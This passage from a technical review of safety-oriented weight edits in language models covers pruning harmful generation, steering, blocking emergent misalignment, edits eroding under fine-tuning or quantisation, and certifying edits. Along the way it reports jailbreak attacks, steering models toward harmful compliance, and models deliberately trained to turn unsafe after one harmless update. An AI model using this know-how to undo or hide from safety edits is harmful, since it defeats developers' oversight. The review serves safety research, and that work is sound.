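where L is the model's loss on a harmful answer, averaged over many examples. To first order, setting w to zero changes the loss by −I. For example, a weight of 0.5 with a gradient of −0.2 scores −0.1, so zeroing it would raise the loss by about 0.1 and make the harmful answer less likely.

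The method selects the weights with the most negative scores on harmful answers, excludes any that also have a large positive or negative score on ordinary instructions, and sets the remaining selected weights to zero. The harmful answers came from a version of the same model whose refusals the researchers had disabled. They used 412 examples each of harmful answers and ordinary instructions, and chose the cut-offs using separate data, accepting up to a 10% relative fall in accuracy on trivia questions.

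In Llama-3.1-8B and two larger Qwen2.5 models, the method zeroed only 0.0005–0.001% of the weights, or about 40,000 to 80,000 in a model with eight billion. The researchers then attacked the models with eight kinds of jailbreak (techniques for getting past refusals). The table shows harmfulness before and after pruning for three of them, on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Attack | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-14B | Qwen2.5-32B |
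|---|---|---|---|
| Translated requests with a role-play prompt | 0.238 → 0.001 | 0.150 → 0.001 | 0.337 → 0.002 |
| 256 fabricated examples of compliance | 0.425 → 0.239 | 0.286 → 0.021 | 0.240 → 0.013 |
| Fine-tuning on harmless data | 0.300 → 0.036 | 0.204 → 0.083 | 0.224 → 0.153 |

Most abilities survived, including maths, coding and general knowledge. Instruction following suffered most, partly because the pruned models refused too often, for instance when asked harmless questions about money. But extra refusals don't account for the whole effect. When the researchers also disabled refusal, the pruned models often answered harmful requests with incoherent text.

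Zeroing the weights found using one kind of harm, such as writing malware, also reduced others, such as hate speech. Zeroing random weights of similar size, or the next weights in the ranking, did not have this effect. B-TAP did not isolate factual knowledge in the same way, so the method does not produce this separation for every target.

The separation seems to come from alignment training. Pre-trained models lost much more general ability than aligned ones for the same reduction in harm. Across checkpoints of OLMo-3-7B, harmful generation became separable from both refusal and general ability only once preference training began. Orgad and colleagues also found that pruned models could still recognise harmful requests and explain the danger, so the edit had impaired the models' ability to produce harmful text but left much of the underlying knowledge in place.

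A second set of experiments tested pruning against emergent misalignment. Pruning a different set of weights before fine-tuning on bad advice reduced misalignment on unrelated questions, and the model still learned to give the bad advice. Pruning the weights for harmful answers did not have this effect, which suggests that harmful answers and emergent misalignment depend on different parts of the model.

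### Whether the two studies conflict

Read at its broadest, Ponkshe and colleagues' claim that safety "is not linearly separable in LLMs" conflicts with what Orgad and colleagues found. Orgad and colleagues set chosen weights to zero, which is a projection in the space that has one coordinate for every weight in the model. They therefore found a linear subspace of weight space that is largely specific to harmful generation.

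Ponkshe and colleagues tested only subspaces made from the main directions of an update, and these can miss a change to a sparse set of weights. For example, adding the same amount to every diagonal entry of a 1,000 × 1,000 matrix changes only 0.1% of the weights, but the change has 1,000 equal singular values, so no small group of directions captures it. Unlike the projections, B-TAP also uses ordinary instructions to find the weights that useful behaviour depends on, and leaves them alone.

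The studies also measured different behaviours. Ponkshe and colleagues gave the models harmful requests directly, so their score depends heavily on whether fine-tuning had weakened refusal. Orgad and colleagues bypassed refusal first, then measured what the model could still write. They found that refusing and generating depend on largely separate weights, so one could overlap with general ability even if the other does not. The tasks differed too. Separating harm from maths that a model learned in the same run may be harder than removing an ability from a finished model.

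The narrower claims are compatible. The main directions of alignment updates are a poor filter for harmful fine-tuning, and a sparse edit can greatly reduce harmful generation with modest side effects. Applying B-TAP to the models that Ponkshe and colleagues fine-tuned on mixed data would show whether the choice of weights or of behaviour matters more.

### A lower bound on spillover

Fine-tuning on a few examples often changes a model's answers to unrelated questions. In *Local Edits, Global Spillover*, Awasthi, Gupta and colleagues prove that some change of this kind is unavoidable when the gradients overlap.

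The simplest case is again a linear model, f(x) = θᵀx. To change its output by r on a unit-length input x, gradient descent adds rx to the weights. This changes the output on another unit-length input z by rc, where c is the cosine similarity between x and z. The squared change on z is therefore c² times the squared change on x, or 36% of it when c = 0.6.

For other models, gradients with respect to the weights replace the inputs. The paper calls the span of the gradients at the fine-tuning examples the tangent space. Let J be the matrix of derivatives of the outputs on an evaluation input with respect to the weights, and let K be the average of JᵀJ over all evaluation inputs. For a small weight change Δ, the average squared change in those outputs is about ΔᵀKΔ. The overlap γ² is the smallest value of vᵀKv among unit vectors v in the tangent space.

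Now suppose that fine-tuning must change its own outputs by a total of |r|, and that a weight change of length one can alter them by at most σ. The weights must then move by at least |r|/σ. If the gradients stay constant, as in a linear model, the whole movement lies in the tangent space, so

average squared change on evaluation inputs ≥ γ²|r|²/σ².

The theorem extends this to nonlinear models, up to a constant factor. It assumes that gradient descent on a squared-error loss fits the examples, and that there are far fewer examples than weights. It also requires the gradients at the examples to be clearly independent of one another, and the requested change to be small enough that the gradients barely shift during training. Language models are usually trained with a different loss and optimiser, so the theorem doesn't directly cover them.

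The bound also weakens as examples are added, because γ² is a minimum over directions in the tangent space. Each example can add a direction, and one direction with no effect on the evaluation inputs makes γ² zero. Even where the bound applies, it concerns only the size of the change and doesn't show whether the new outputs are worse.

In experiments on linear models and small neural networks with 80-dimensional inputs, Awasthi and colleagues changed the labels of a few examples from one population, fine-tuned on them, and measured the effect on another population. The effect grew with the overlap between the two populations. Penalising distance from the original weights made the weights move less, but when the overlap was large, the effect on the other population was still large, so keeping an update small is not enough to keep it local.

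A developer who calculates the weight change can leave the tangent space. In the linear example, adding r(x − cz)/(1 − c²) to the weights changes the output on x by r and leaves the output on z unchanged. The null-space filter relies on the same freedom. Keeping the output on z fixed requires a larger weight change, 1.25r instead of r at c = 0.6, which can disturb inputs nobody thought to protect. If c = 1, no weight change can alter one output without altering the other.

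### Choosing the least damaging intervention

If some damage is unavoidable, the developer can still choose where it falls. Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Minimizing Collateral Damage in Activation Steering*, do this with COAST, a method that changes activations at run time. Let h be the current activation and d the target direction, both scaled to length one. COAST looks for a new activation h′, also of length one, that minimises

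(h′ − h)ᵀΣ(h′ − h), subject to dᵀh′ = α.

α sets the strength of the steering. The matrix Σ is the average of aaᵀ over activations a from ordinary text, so the method penalises movement more along directions that the model uses heavily. If the penalty is the same in every direction, the best choice is to rotate h straight towards d, which is called Slerp. Otherwise, COAST starts from that rotation and improves it step by step while keeping the length and α fixed.

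Suppose d = (1, 0, 0), h = (0, 1, 0) and α = 0.6, and only the component along g = (0.6, 0, 0.8) needs protecting. Slerp gives (0.6, 0.8, 0), which changes that component from 0 to 0.36. The point (0.6, 0.66, −0.45) has the same length and the same component along d, but keeps the component along g at 0. It is further from h, with a squared distance of 0.68 instead of 0.40.

The experiments steered four models towards complying with harmful requests, then measured how often this succeeded and how accurate the models were on ordinary tasks. At equal success rates, accuracy was up to 20 points higher with COAST than with simply adding a vector to the activations. But most of that advantage seems to come from preserving the activation's length, because Slerp, which also preserves it, did almost as well. Averaged over steering strengths on Llama-3.2-3B, COAST had a success rate of 54.8% and accuracy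 of 60.4%, compared with 52.7% and 60.1% for Slerp. On Qwen2.5-14B, COAST was slightly worse than Slerp on both measures. With only 100 questions per task, differences this small could be noise.

Nguyen and colleagues report a correlation stronger than −0.9 between their damage measure and accuracy. But they varied the strength of steering, and stronger steering would raise the damage and lower the accuracy even if Σ were a poor guide to which directions matter. Σ also reflects how much the model uses a direction on the sampled text, so a direction that matters only on rare inputs, such as dangerous requests, may get little protection. A developer can weight the directions differently, but has to know which ones need more protection.

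Like MANCE, COAST computes a separate change for each activation, so a weight matrix cannot reproduce it exactly. LEACE also minimises the change it makes, but avoids this problem by using one fixed formula for every activation.

### Blocking new reliance on a factor

Edits made with COAST and LEACE both disturb something the model already uses. When the unwanted behaviour comes from fine-tuning, a developer may be able to leave the existing mechanism alone and instead stop the training run from making more use of it. Gilligan-Lee, Egan and colleagues (2026) propose a method for this, GRASP, in *Unsupervised Identification and Removal of Spurious Correlations During Fine-Tuning*.

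They start from the idea that a dataset can teach a task and an unwanted factor together. Insecure code, for instance, may also teach the persona of someone who hides flaws on purpose. As evidence, they cite an experiment by Betley and colleagues in which the same kind of code did not cause emergent misalignment when it was presented as teaching material.

GRASP has three stages:

1. Fine-tune the model with LoRA in the ordinary way.
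2. For each matrix, find the largest singular component of the weight change, with output direction u and input direction v.
3. Discard that adapter and train again from the original model, replacing each gradient G with G − (uᵀGv)uvᵀ.

The replacement keeps uᵀWv at its original value. If u and v both point along the first axis, GRASP holds only the top-left entry of W constant, whereas projecting u out of W would set the whole first row to zero. With the AdamW optimiser the constraint is only approximate, but little of the blocked component remained in the updates. In one model, its average share of the update's length fell from 0.72 to 0.015.

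GRASP needs no labels for the unwanted factor, so it has to assume that the factor produces the largest component. The first theorem supposes that the factor pushes every example's gradient along the same rank-one matrix, with average strength s. The useful task has a mean gradient of size t, spread evenly over R components. If u* and v* are the factor's true directions, then

|uᵀu*| · |vᵀv*| ≥ 1 − 2t/(s√R) − an error that shrinks with more examples.

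For example, with t = s/2 and R = 25, the guaranteed value approaches 0.8 as the amount of data grows. A second theorem shows that GRASP removes nearly all of the factor's contribution and at most about 1/√R of the task's, which is 20% here.

These guarantees depend on s being much larger than t. Gilligan-Lee and colleagues argue that an unexpected persona should produce large gradients because the original model did not associate it with the task. They also found that the first singular value averaged 2.3 to 2.8 times the second in the two smaller models they tested. But a dominant component could also come from the inputs that all the examples share, as *The Geometry of Learning* would lead us to expect. Running the same procedure on harmless data would help distinguish these explanations.

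The main test used a 32-billion-parameter Qwen coding model fine-tuned on insecure code. CAFT, an earlier method, deletes labelled directions from the activations during training. The table shows how often each model's coherent answers to general questions were misaligned, and the last column shows how well each model learned the narrow task.

| Method | Misaligned answers (%) | Insecure code (%) |
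|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 4.0 | 93.9 |
| CAFT with principal components | 0.5 | 84.8 |
| CAFT with a sparse autoencoder | 2.4 | 87.3 |
| Gradient filter with labelled direction, two passes | 3.3 | 93.6 |
| GRASP, three passes | 0.0 | 92.3 |

GRASP gave the best combination of the two measures. The labelled direction had kept misalignment to 0.6% after one pass through the data, but not after two. This failure resembles the rerouting that caused BLOCK-EM to fail.

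A smaller model, fine-tuned on bad medical advice, allows a closer comparison between blocking and deleting. After ordinary training, 2.7% of its answers to general questions were misaligned. GRASP reduced this to 0.5% and left the score for following the medical training style at 2.28 out of 5. Deleting directions from the same first stage while the model ran reduced misalignment to 0.3%, but the style score fell to 1.18 and the model refused 65 of 800 general questions. We would expect this pattern if the model also uses the deleted directions for the task.

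The third test used financial posts from Reddit, chosen so that 70% leaned to the political right. Ordinary fine-tuning raised the model's rate of right-leaning answers on unrelated topics from 0.336 to 0.473, while fine-tuning with GRASP raised it only to 0.397. Fine-tuning made the financial answers worse with or without GRASP. Their score for financial substance fell from 1.69 out of 5 to 0.99 with GRASP and 0.77 without it.

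GRASP can only prevent a fine-tuning run from adding to a behaviour. The developer of the sycophantic assistant would need the original training data and a second run, and any sycophancy that the model had before fine-tuning would remain.

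## Whether an edit survives later changes to the model

A released model rarely keeps the same weights for long. Its developer or its users fine-tune it for new tasks, and people who run it on smaller machines store the weights in fewer bits. Each of these steps changes the weights, so a proof about the old weights doesn't apply to the new ones.

### What one more training step can do

Suppose a developer has projected a direction d out of an output matrix, so that dᵀW′ = 0. Fine-tuning then adds a change U, and the row that determines what the matrix writes along d becomes dᵀ(W′ + U) = dᵀU. One gradient step on one token gives U = −ηδxᵀ, where x is the matrix's input, δ is the gradient of the loss with respect to its output, and η is the step size. Therefore

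dᵀU = −η(dᵀδ)xᵀ.

This is zero only if the loss does not depend on the stream's component along d. The edit stopped matrices from writing along d, but later layers can still respond to that direction, so the equation will usually no longer hold after a single training step.

Further training can also bring the behaviour back while the equation still holds, if the model learns to produce it through other directions. This seems to have happened when Ustaomeroglu and Qu trained their protected model for longer. We therefore have to measure separately whether the edit is still in the weights and whether the behaviour has returned.

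### Embedded steering after ordinary fine-tuning

Glass and colleagues made both measurements on three Llama models, Qwen3-14B and SOLAR-10.7B. They projected a refusal direction completely out of the Llama models and partially out of the other two, where the strength varied by layer. In separate edits, they shortened answers by amplifying a brevity direction d, using W′ = W + a·ddᵀW.

They then trained all the weights of each edited model in one of two ways. Supervised fine-tuning used 262,144 examples from a general instruction dataset, of which about 0.1% were refusals. Reinforcement learning used about 420 updates, with a reward model scoring the edited model's own answers. The table gives averages over the five models. The refusal rate comes from 100 harmful requests, and the response length from 300 questions that asked for a very brief answer.

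| Stage | Refusal rate | Answer length (tokens) |
|---|---|---|
| Before the edit | 0.90 | 107.8 |
| After the edit | 0.06 | 60.7 |
| Edit, then supervised fine-tuning | 0.61 | 68.6 |
| Edit, then reinforcement learning | 0.07 | 59.4 |

The models varied widely around these averages. After supervised fine-tuning, the refusal rate ranged from 45% in Llama-3-8B to 86% in Qwen3-14B. SOLAR refused 62% of requests, slightly more than before the edit. Answers stayed short in all three Llama models, but SOLAR's returned to their original length.

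Some of the refusal edit's effect survived supervised fine-tuning. Unedited models given the same fine-tuning refused 94% of requests on average, so the edit still lowered the refusal rate by 33 percentage points, compared with 84 before fine-tuning.

Glass and colleagues think that an edit erodes when the training data favours the opposite behaviour. This fits the average results, since the instruction data contained refusals but little that encouraged long answers. It doesn't explain SOLAR's loss of brevity, and they didn't test the idea directly by varying the share of refusals in the data. They also warn against comparing the two training methods. The reinforcement learning run used a tenth of the learning rate and fewer steps, so it may have preserved the edits only because it changed the weights less.

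To measure the edit itself, they compared the length of the row dᵀW at each stage:

ρ = (|dᵀW_tuned| − |dᵀW_edited|) / (|dᵀW_original| − |dᵀW_edited|).

A value of 0 means the row is as long as it was just after the edit, and 1 means it has regained its original length. The average of 0.4% mentioned earlier covers all 20 runs, none of which exceeded 2%. Even in the supervised runs where refusal came back, the average was only 1%. A more direct measure, the fraction of the edit that the training update cancelled, never exceeded 0.79%. Across runs, the recovery of the behaviour did not correlate significantly with the recovery of the row.

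Training changed the matrices about 2.9 times as much along d as along a random direction. But in the fully projected models, the row that training added was almost perpendicular to the one the edit had deleted (cosine 0.071), so the matrices had begun to write weakly along d in response to different inputs than before the edit.

The paper concludes that fine-tuning works around the edit instead of erasing it. That is probably right, but the measurements don't establish it, because a short row can still write a lot along d. For example, if the deleted row was (0, 10) and harmful requests give the matrix the input (10, 0.1), the old row wrote 1 along d. A new row of (0.1, 0) is perpendicular to the old one and has 1% of its length, yet it also writes 1. Glass and colleagues measured only the attention and MLP output matrices, and they didn't trace the new route the model uses to refuse. They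 expect that projecting d out a second time would no longer stop the refusals, but they haven't tested this.

### How curvature can bend an update towards safety

In that experiment, some of the training data opposed the edit. Fine-tuning on data that seems unrelated to safety can also make a model less safe. Springer, Lee and colleagues (2026) propose a geometric explanation for this in *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse*.

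They score a skill, such as refusing harmful requests, by the average log-probability the model gives to ideal responses. They assume that the starting weights θ* reproduce the ideal distribution of responses exactly. The score is then at its maximum, so a small weight change Δ has no first-order effect on it, and the loss of alignment is

½ΔᵀFΔ + terms of order |Δ|³.

F is the Fisher information matrix, the average of vvᵀ, where v is the gradient of the log-probability of a response that the model itself produces. A small change in the weights along an eigenvector of F with a large eigenvalue alters the responses a lot. The k eigenvectors with the largest eigenvalues span the sensitive subspace, and the matrix Q projects a vector onto that subspace.

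In a model with n weights, a random update has on average only k/n of its squared length in this subspace. With a billion weights and k = 1,000, that is one part in a million, which suggests that unrelated fine-tuning should be harmless. Springer and colleagues argue that this reasoning fails when three conditions all hold, which they jointly call the Alignment Instability Condition. Let g be the gradient of the fine-tuning loss at θ*, and H the matrix of that loss's second derivatives.

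1. Low-rank sensitivity: the k leading eigenvalues of F are all at least λ, and the rest add up to no more than a small number ε.
2. Initial orthogonality: the fine-tuning gradient barely touches the sensitive subspace, |Qg| ≤ ε.
3. Curvature coupling: the change in the gradient does reach the subspace, |F^½QHg| ≥ γ.

Training that follows the gradient in very small steps moves the weights with velocity −g. As the weights move, the gradient changes too, and this gives the path an acceleration of Hg. After time t,

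θ(t) − θ* = −tg + ½t²Hg + terms of order t³.

If Qg = 0, the first term contributes nothing inside the sensitive subspace, and the drift there is ½t²QHg, which grows with the square of time. The alignment loss grows with the square of the drift. Putting the two together gives a loss of at least about

½(½γt²)² = γ²t⁴/8.

Doubling the amount of training, t, multiplies the damage by 16. If the gradient overlapped with the sensitive subspace from the start, the drift would be proportional to t and the damage to t², so the damage would begin sooner but only quadruple with each doubling.

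A model with two weights, a and b, can show the effect. Suppose the alignment loss is ½b², so only b affects safety, and the fine-tuning loss is −a − ab. At a = b = 0, the gradient of the fine-tuning loss is (−1, 0), so training begins by increasing a alone, and a developer who inspected only this gradient would see no threat to b. But once a is positive, increasing b also lowers the fine-tuning loss. After a short time t, a is about t and b is about t²/2, so the alignment loss is about t⁴/8.

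Springer and colleagues take this as evidence against null-space filters. Their conclusion holds for a filter applied once, at the start, but a filter that removes the sensitive component from every update, as Peng and colleagues' algorithm does, would keep b at zero in the example. Such a filter can still fail if the sensitive directions rotate during training, and the paper says that the filter would then have to track them.

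The condition is also not enough to establish the fourth-power law. The proof's lower bound is a t⁴ term minus an error of order |Δ|³. The weights move a distance proportional to t, so this error is of order t³. For very small t, t³ is larger than t⁴, so the bound is negative and guarantees nothing. The law can hold only in a window late enough for the t⁴ term to dominate and early enough for the approximations to remain accurate, and the proof doesn't show that such a window exists. The two-weight example avoids this problem because its alignment loss has no cubic term. The analysis also describes plain gradient descent with tiny steps, not the AdamW optimiser that developers normally use.

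The experiments test parts of the theory. To check for low-rank sensitivity, the researchers computed gradients on 100 safe answers, randomly projected them to 4,096 dimensions, and built a Fisher matrix for each weight matrix. A few eigenvalues were much larger than the rest. However, if each answer contributes one gradient, a Fisher matrix built this way has at most 100 non-zero eigenvalues for any model, so the sample size explains part of this pattern.

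They then fine-tuned two small models on seven datasets. The table gives the results for Llama-3.2-3B as a judge model's average harmfulness rating, from 1 to 5, on 520 harmful requests.

| Fine-tuning data | All weights trained | LoRA |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.11 | 1.11 |
| Dialogue summaries | 1.77 | 1.10 |
| Maths problems | 1.38 | 1.10 |
| Ordinary instructions selected to weaken safety | 3.70 | 1.18 |
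| Risky financial advice | 3.82 | 4.71 |
| Bad medical advice | 3.65 | 2.46 |
| Explicitly harmful answers | 4.51 | 4.89 |

They also calculated an overlap score, ΔᵀFΔ, for each run from the compressed weight change. When they trained all the weights, bad advice and harmful answers scored higher than the benign datasets. But the selected instructions scored about as low as benign data, despite a harmfulness rating of 3.70. With LoRA, the overlap score had no clear relation to harmfulness.

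These results support the idea that some weight directions matter more for safety than others. They don't test the new part of the theory, because the researchers didn't measure how the damage grows with time or the curvature coupling, which they thought would take too much computation. The paper's claim that degradation is "structurally inevitable" applies only to models and tasks that satisfy the condition. Llama was no more harmful after LoRA training on summaries or maths than before.

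### Identical outputs, different next steps

Bakman and colleagues prove that, apart from the difficulty of curvature, a developer can't tell from a particular model's outputs how it will respond to training.

Their proof uses two linear layers in a row, f(x) = W₂W₁x. For any invertible matrix A, replacing W₁ with A⁻¹W₁ and W₂ with W₂A leaves the product unchanged, since W₂AA⁻¹W₁ = W₂W₁. The two versions therefore give the same output on every input. But gradient descent updates each layer separately, and each layer's gradient depends on the other layer's weights.

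The simplest case has two layers with one weight each. In one version both weights are 1, and in the other they are 0.1 and 10, so both versions compute f(x) = x. Suppose each version then takes one gradient step of size 0.01 on a squared-error loss, with an input of 1 and a target of 0.9. In the first version, both weights fall to 0.999 and the output falls from 1 to 0.998. In the second, the weights become 0.09 and 9.9999 and the output falls to 0.900, a change about 50 times as large.

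With a single hidden number, A can only change how far the model moves. With two or more, it can also change what the model learns about other inputs. Suppose the training example has input x and error e. Apart from a term that doesn't involve A, the step changes the output on another input x₀ by

−ηe[(W₂AAᵀW₂ᵀ)(xᵀx₀) + (A⁻¹W₁x)ᵀ(A⁻¹W₁x₀)].

The last product compares the two inputs' hidden-layer representations after A⁻¹ has stretched them. By choosing the direction and amount of stretching, we can make that product positive or negative and as large in magnitude as we like. Because the result varies continuously with the amount of stretching, some A gives exactly the forbidden output on x₀ after the step.

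The theorem holds for any forbidden pair and any update data that meet mild conditions. The training examples must produce some error, their error-weighted sum must not be perpendicular to x₀, and the hidden vectors of that sum and x₀ must not be parallel. The proof assumes squared-error loss and updates to these two layers only. A second theorem shows that the number of forbidden answers a model can hide in this way can grow in proportion to the width of the hidden layer.

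No test of a model's outputs, even with unlimited queries, can therefore certify that the model will remain aligned after an update. The same construction shows that the equation a projection guarantees, dᵀW₂ = 0, can't certify this either. If it holds, then dᵀW₂A = 0 too, so both versions satisfy the equation and can still behave differently after the next step.

Bakman and colleagues also deliberately trained language models to have this kind of fragility. They used a 3-billion-weight Llama and a 7-billion-weight Mistral, and tested safety, honesty and privacy. The altered models did about as well as the originals on standard tests, but failed badly after one gradient step on harmless instruction data. The same step barely changed the originals. The fragility mostly carried over to other instruction data, but it was much weaker when the step used maths problems, and the researchers couldn't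 produce it with a very small step size. Unlike the models in the theorem, these didn't match the originals' outputs exactly, so a sufficiently thorough test might in principle have told them apart.

Whether such fragility arises by itself is unknown. Bakman and colleagues say they "do not claim that such behavior commonly emerges in standard training pipelines", though they think milder forms, which need several updates, may occur naturally. For a developer who made the edit and knows the model's history, the theorem mainly means that good test results don't show the edit will last. The risk is greater for someone who downloads a model from an unknown source.

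### Forgotten knowledge that comes back

The most direct evidence on whether edits last comes from unlearning, in which developers train a model to lose particular texts or facts. Like a weight edit, unlearning aims to remove one thing and leave the rest unchanged, but it changes the weights through training instead of calculating the change directly.

Researchers can test whether unlearned information is still in a model by fine-tuning the model on half of the forgotten material and then questioning it about the other half. The second half isn't in the new training data, so if the model recovers it, the information must still have been in the weights. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) reports that Deeb and Roger used this test in 2024 and found that more than 88% of the knowledge came back after leading unlearning methods had been applied.

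*Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) reports that unlearned models tend to recover forgotten content even after fine-tuning on a separate, benign dataset. *Not All Change Is Damage* (2026) describes recovery even when the new questions are about different fictional authors and share only their sentence structure with the forgotten ones. A model trained from scratch without the forgotten content should not recover it, so it is a useful control.

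*Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning* (2026) suggests that unlearning lowers the probability of the forgotten answers but can leave the underlying knowledge intact, so training on related text can raise their probability again. This account covers knowledge a model acquired in fine-tuning, not in pre-training.

Quantisation can bring back unlearned knowledge without any further training. It stores each weight in fewer bits by rounding it to the nearest of a few allowed values. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization*, tested unlearning methods designed to preserve a model's usefulness. The unlearned models retained 21% of the targeted knowledge on average, but 83% after 4-bit quantisation. Quantising to 8 bits changed little.

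Their explanation is that unlearning moves the weights too little. If the largest weight is 200, 4-bit rounding has steps of 25, and every weight between −12.5 and 12.5 becomes zero. Moving a weight from 3 to 5 has no effect on the stored model. With 8 bits the steps are about 1.6, so the change survives. Mishra and Mehreen (2026) also found in *QUAIL* that typical unlearning updates are too small to cross the rounding thresholds.

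Small size can't be the whole explanation, because a few weights always lie close to a rounding threshold. If the rounded values are 25 units apart, changing every weight by 1 moves about one weight in 25 to the next value. Each of those moves by 25, so the average change is still 1. *BFloat16 Writeback Freezing Makes LLM Unlearning Fragile to Wide-Gap Four-Bit Quantization* (Yuan and Yuan, 2026) argues that small changes spread over many weights normally survive for this reason. It traces much of the failure to a 16-bit number format that some unlearning code uses during training. In this format, a weight of 0.02 can move only in jumps of about 0.00012, so a training step of 0.00001 is rounded away. In two widely used codebases, 83–95% of the weights never moved. The changes were concentrated in weights near zero, which coarse 4-bit formats round back to zero.

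To test this, Yuan and Yuan changed only how training rounds the weights, rounding up or down at random so that small changes are kept on average. On a benchmark of news articles, random rounding lowered the score for reproducing forgotten text after 4-bit quantisation from 30.2 to 0.09. The models in that comparison had forgotten more than they should have, so a comparison from earlier in training is more informative. In that earlier comparison, quantisation raised the score by 24.9 points with ordinary rounding and by 2.1 points with random rounding. These figures come from three runs of one 7-billion-weight model. With random rounding at the same learning rate, some models also lost useful knowledge.

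Other results suggest that unlearning can be made to survive quantisation, though not uniformly. *Forgetting That Sticks* (2026) found some recovery of forgotten material after 4-bit rounding with every gradient-based method it tested, and proposes a minimum size for each weight change. The method in *Fast Unlearning at Scale via Margin Self-Correction* (2026) kept the score for reproducing forgotten news articles at 5.8 after 4-bit rounding, well below the 20.1 of a model that never saw them, but the score on questions about those articles rose by 9.4 points, to 28.8. *KUDA* (2026) reports no consistent recovery at 8 or 4 bits, with some loss of general usefulness.

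These studies all tested edits made by training, and Glass and colleagues left quantisation of their projections to future work. For a rough estimate, suppose the weights in a matrix have a typical size of s and are rounded in steps of s/2, which gives rounding errors of about 0.14s. If the errors are independent, the entries of the row dᵀW′, which the edit had set to zero, also become about 0.14s, compared with about s before the edit. The exact guarantee is lost, and the matrix writes along d again at about a seventh of its original strength. But the new row is essentially random and unlike the old one, so quantisation alone seems unlikely to restore the behaviour as it restored the forgotten text.

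## Testing and proving that an edit worked

Nearly all the evidence that weight edits remove a behaviour comes from running the edited model on sample prompts. For small networks, Uddin and colleagues prove that an edit removes one skill and keeps another on every input in a region. They also prove that a finite set of tests can't establish this for the whole region.

### Certificates and the certified radius

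Suppose a network has two outputs, g_A and g_B, each positive when the network shows the corresponding skill. A developer wants to remove skill A and keep skill B. Each input is a list of numbers between 0 and 1, and a region is a box in which each number has its own range.

A certificate of removal proves that the edited network has g_A(x) ≤ 0 for every x in a region where the unedited network had g_A(x) > 0. A certificate of preservation proves that the edited network has g_B(x) > 0 throughout the region where skill B should appear and g_B(x) ≤ 0 throughout the region where it shouldn't.

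The certified radius of a claim is the largest distance by which every side of the box it covers can move outwards, within the allowed inputs, before the claim fails. For example, suppose the claim is that g(x) = max(0, 0.5 − x) is positive for x from 0 to 0.2. The claim holds until the right-hand edge reaches 0.5, so the radius is 0.3. A prover can find the radius by testing a distance, increasing it if the claim holds or decreasing it if the claim fails, and halving the step each time.

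An output can stay below zero and still respond to the input that used to trigger the skill. To measure this response, the researchers calculated an upper bound on how much g_A can change when only the triggering input changes. In one small network, the edit cut the maximum change from 22 to less than 0.001. In another, where the two skills were entangled, removal was certified even though the maximum change fell only from 63 to 10. We might expect the skill to return more easily in the second network if later training shifted the output upwards.

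### Why a finite set of tests is not enough

The impossibility proof uses three ReLU units, which compute ρ(z) = max(0, z). Suppose a tester checks an edited network with a single input at 0, 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 1. Three units can add this term to g_A:

t(x) = 100[ρ(x − 0.41) − 2ρ(x − 0.45) + ρ(x − 0.49)].

The term is zero up to 0.41, rises to 4 at 0.45 and falls back to zero at 0.49, forming a tent. It stays at zero after that because the slopes 100, −200 and 100 sum to zero. If the rest of the edited output is −2, the tester sees −2 at every test point, because none lies between 0.41 and 0.49. But g_A is positive between 0.43 and 0.47, so the skill survives there. In the unedited network, other neurons produced the skill across the whole region and hid the tent. The edit deletes those neurons but leaves the tent.

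Any finite set of test points leaves gaps, and the tent function can be narrow enough to fit inside one. Even a full proof that the edit preserved skill B would not reveal the problem, because B can depend on a different input.

Choosing each test based on earlier answers doesn't help the tester. Suppose a procedure without randomness tests a network from which an edit really has removed the skill. We can then add a tent that is zero at every input the procedure tried and tall enough to make g_A positive between two of them. The new network gives the same answers at those inputs, so the procedure tries the same inputs and reaches the same verdict. If such a procedure approves any properly edited network, it must also approve one that still has the skill.

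The theorem covers deterministic black-box tests, but random tests can still bound how much of the skill survives. If the skill survives in a fraction δ of the region, m random points all miss it with probability (1 − δ)^m. With δ = 0.0000015, a thousand random points would all miss it 99.85% of the time.

The theorem also doesn't cover analysis that reads the weights. Such analysis can help because a narrow, tall tent needs steep slopes. If a developer can show from the weights that g_A never changes by more than L per unit of distance (L is a Lipschitz constant), then g_A can't become positive within a distance of m/L from a test where it equals −m. In the example, L is 100 and m is 2, so tests 0.04 apart would have been enough. But the number of grid points grows exponentially with the number of inputs. Even two points per input would mean 2⁴⁴⁸ tests for a network with 448 inputs.

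### Edits that pass every test

Uddin and colleagues built a two-input network with two skills, A and B, and ablated (switched off) the neurons for skill A. The edited network passed all 40,401 tests on a 201 × 201 grid and 300 random tests, and a proof confirmed that it had kept skill B. An exact solver then found an input on which skill A survived. The input lay in a band 0.0006 wide, between grid points 0.002 apart.

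They also looked for such failures in networks they had trained in the ordinary way. Of 160 edited networks with four or five inputs, three passed a full grid, 1,000 random tests and the checks on skill B, but the solver found a surviving input in each of the three. None of the 160 networks with two or three inputs failed in this way. Two million random points also missed the surviving pockets, so we can be 95% confident that each pocket fills less than 0.00015% of the input space.

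Pockets this small hardly matter when a network is used on random inputs, but an attacker could search for them, as people search for jailbreaks. The experiment doesn't show how often larger models have such pockets or how easily someone could find them by searching through prompts.

### Two ways to prove a claim

The exact solver, Z3, treats the weights as exact fractions and each ReLU as a choice between two cases, where the output is either its input z or zero. It searches the region for an input that breaks the claim, and either finds a counterexample or proves that none exists. The number of combinations of cases can double with every ReLU, so the method works only for small networks.

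For a transformer, the claim has to cover every sequence of tokens. Checking each sequence separately took too long, so Uddin and colleagues let the input at each position be any weighted average of the token embeddings. This larger set of inputs includes every real sequence, so a proof for it covers them all. For a transformer with one attention head, a width of eight and six tokens, the solver took 230 seconds to prove a claim that also covered small changes to the embeddings. At a width of 12, it exceeded its 300-second limit.

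Ordinary transformers also use exponentials and division, which this exact encoding can't express. For these models, the researchers use bound propagation, which calculates upper and lower limits on each layer's values and carries them forward to the output. For example, if the input z to a ReLU lies between −1 and 3, its output is never above the line 0.75(z + 1). At z = 0, this line gives 0.75, but the true output is 0. Bound propagation never proves a false claim, but such gaps can add up over many layers and prevent it from proving a true one.

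### Results on transformers

The exact solver certified an edit to a small transformer with a simplified kind of attention. The edit removed skill A by switching off an attention head and three MLP neurons. Switching off only the attention heads or only the MLP left skill A working, so a developer who tested them separately could have missed half of the mechanism. The certified radius for the removal was 0.016. Skill B still worked throughout its region, but its certified radius fell from 0.034 to 0.013.

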